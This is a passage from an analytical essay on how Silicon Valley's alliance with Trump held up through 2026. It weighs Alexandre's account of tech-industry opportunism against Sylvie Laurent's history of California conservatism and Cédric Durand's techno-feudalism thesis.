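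The alliance came under severe strain about nineteen months after Alexandre expressed his doubt, but "longtemps" (long) is too vague to judge his doubt right or wrong. He was right that Trump's voters and the technology leaders wanted different things, but immigration was not the main cause of the trouble in 2026. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026), attributed the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres and fear of AI. The same anger had already appeared on the right. In June, Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) described opposition to AI inside Trump's coalition, with the activist Amy Kremer among its leading voices.

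Trump still supported his friends in the industry. On 23 November Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that Jensen Huang would return as chief executive after Trump intervened with the board. Huang had stepped down during a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China, though the attorney general implied there was no evidence that he had broken the law. Scribner (2026) reported in *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker* that some of Trump's strongest supporters were outraged because they thought he was putting billionaires and China ahead of national security. This is close to the division Alexandre had described, with the president siding with the technology elite.

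### Opportunism, old roots or a new feudalism

The speed with which companies began hiring Democrats supports Alexandre's emphasis on opportunism. He also allowed for pressure, saying that some leaders had come over to Trump late and "sous la contrainte" (under constraint). In *Les nouveaux conseillers du prince*, published the day before the Le Monde interview, El Hilali (2025) likewise raised blackmail as a possible motive, alongside conviction and opportunism.

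The historian Sylvie Laurent thinks it is wrong to speak of a sudden turn to the right. In *La Contre-révolution californienne*, she recalls that Stanford long promoted racial theories, worked closely with the military, and houses the conservative Hoover Institution. California was also home to the novelist Ayn Rand, an early influence on American libertarianism, and to the New Right of Orange County. Laurent suggests that the digital revolution and Ronald Reagan's shared the aim of freeing the economy from its restraints and remaking the individual. She points out that Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, voted heavily for Reagan in 1980 and 1984.

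Alexandre agrees with part of this. He told Le Monde that a "minoritaire mais influente" (minority but influential) line of reactionary conservatives goes back to the origins of Stanford, and that Thiel, Sacks and Musk are its distant heirs. He says they believe that affirmative action and the place given to minorities are leading the country into mediocrity, and that it should favour the best minds and entrepreneurs, who often turn out to be white male engineers. He and Laurent also object to explaining the industry by its bosses' personalities. They disagree about how much of Silicon Valley the reactionary tradition accounts for. Reagan won 49 of the 50 states in 1984, so the Santa Clara vote is weak evidence about the region in particular, and Alexandre's figures for 2024 suggest that most of its voters no longer vote Republican. Laurent's history is more useful for explaining why people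 like Thiel already had ideas and institutions to draw on when Trump offered them an opening.

The economist Cédric Durand starts from almost the same grievances as Alexandre: Khan's competition policy, the Democrats' hostility to cryptocurrencies and their tax plans. In *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, he asks whether the move to Trump was simple opportunism or a historic break, and bets on the break. By techno-feudalism he means an economy in which large technology companies invest to gain control over areas of social life, make others dependent on them, and then charge for that dependence. As the companies gather knowledge and computing power, they also take over functions that used to be the state's. His evidence includes two decrees from Trump's first day back in office. One ended a requirement that developers of risky AI systems share their safety tests with the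 government. The other set up the Department of Government Efficiency under Musk, with access to unclassified data across federal agencies.

Alexandre came closest to this view in an interview for the February 2025 issue of Alternatives économiques. *Elon Musk et la Tech veulent réduire la sphère publique* (Delépine, 2025) quotes him in its headline as saying that Musk and tech want to shrink the public sphere for the benefit of the private one. That attributes a common aim to the whole industry, but a few weeks later he told Le Monde that Trump's supporters were a minority within it. The headline may have shortened what he said. The two statements are also compatible if he thinks many Democrats in Silicon Valley want private companies to do more of what governments do now. In 2023, he said the region combines advanced social progressivism with a capitalism that turns its back on the welfare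 state.

Even so, the industry Alexandre describes is quite unlike a feudal one, because it has thousands of small companies and even giants such as Yahoo can lose their place. The critic Evgeny Morozov has made a related objection to Durand, that technology companies invest heavily to beat one another, as capitalists always have. The reply in Contretemps is that Morozov's objection considers only individual companies, while private investment across the whole economy collapsed after 2008. The huge sums going into AI fit Morozov's description, though companies could also be spending them in the hope of making everyone dependent on them later.

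The events of late 2026 count against the strongest version of Durand's thesis. Technology companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an election and mostly lost, and Democrats planned to make their executives testify under oath. A president was also able to get Nvidia's chief executive reinstated, which led Steve Bannon, his former strategist, to ask whether the president was nationalising the company. Durand never thought the outcome inevitable. As proof that governments can still refuse, he cites Libra, Facebook's plan for a private currency, which American authorities had stopped by 2021.
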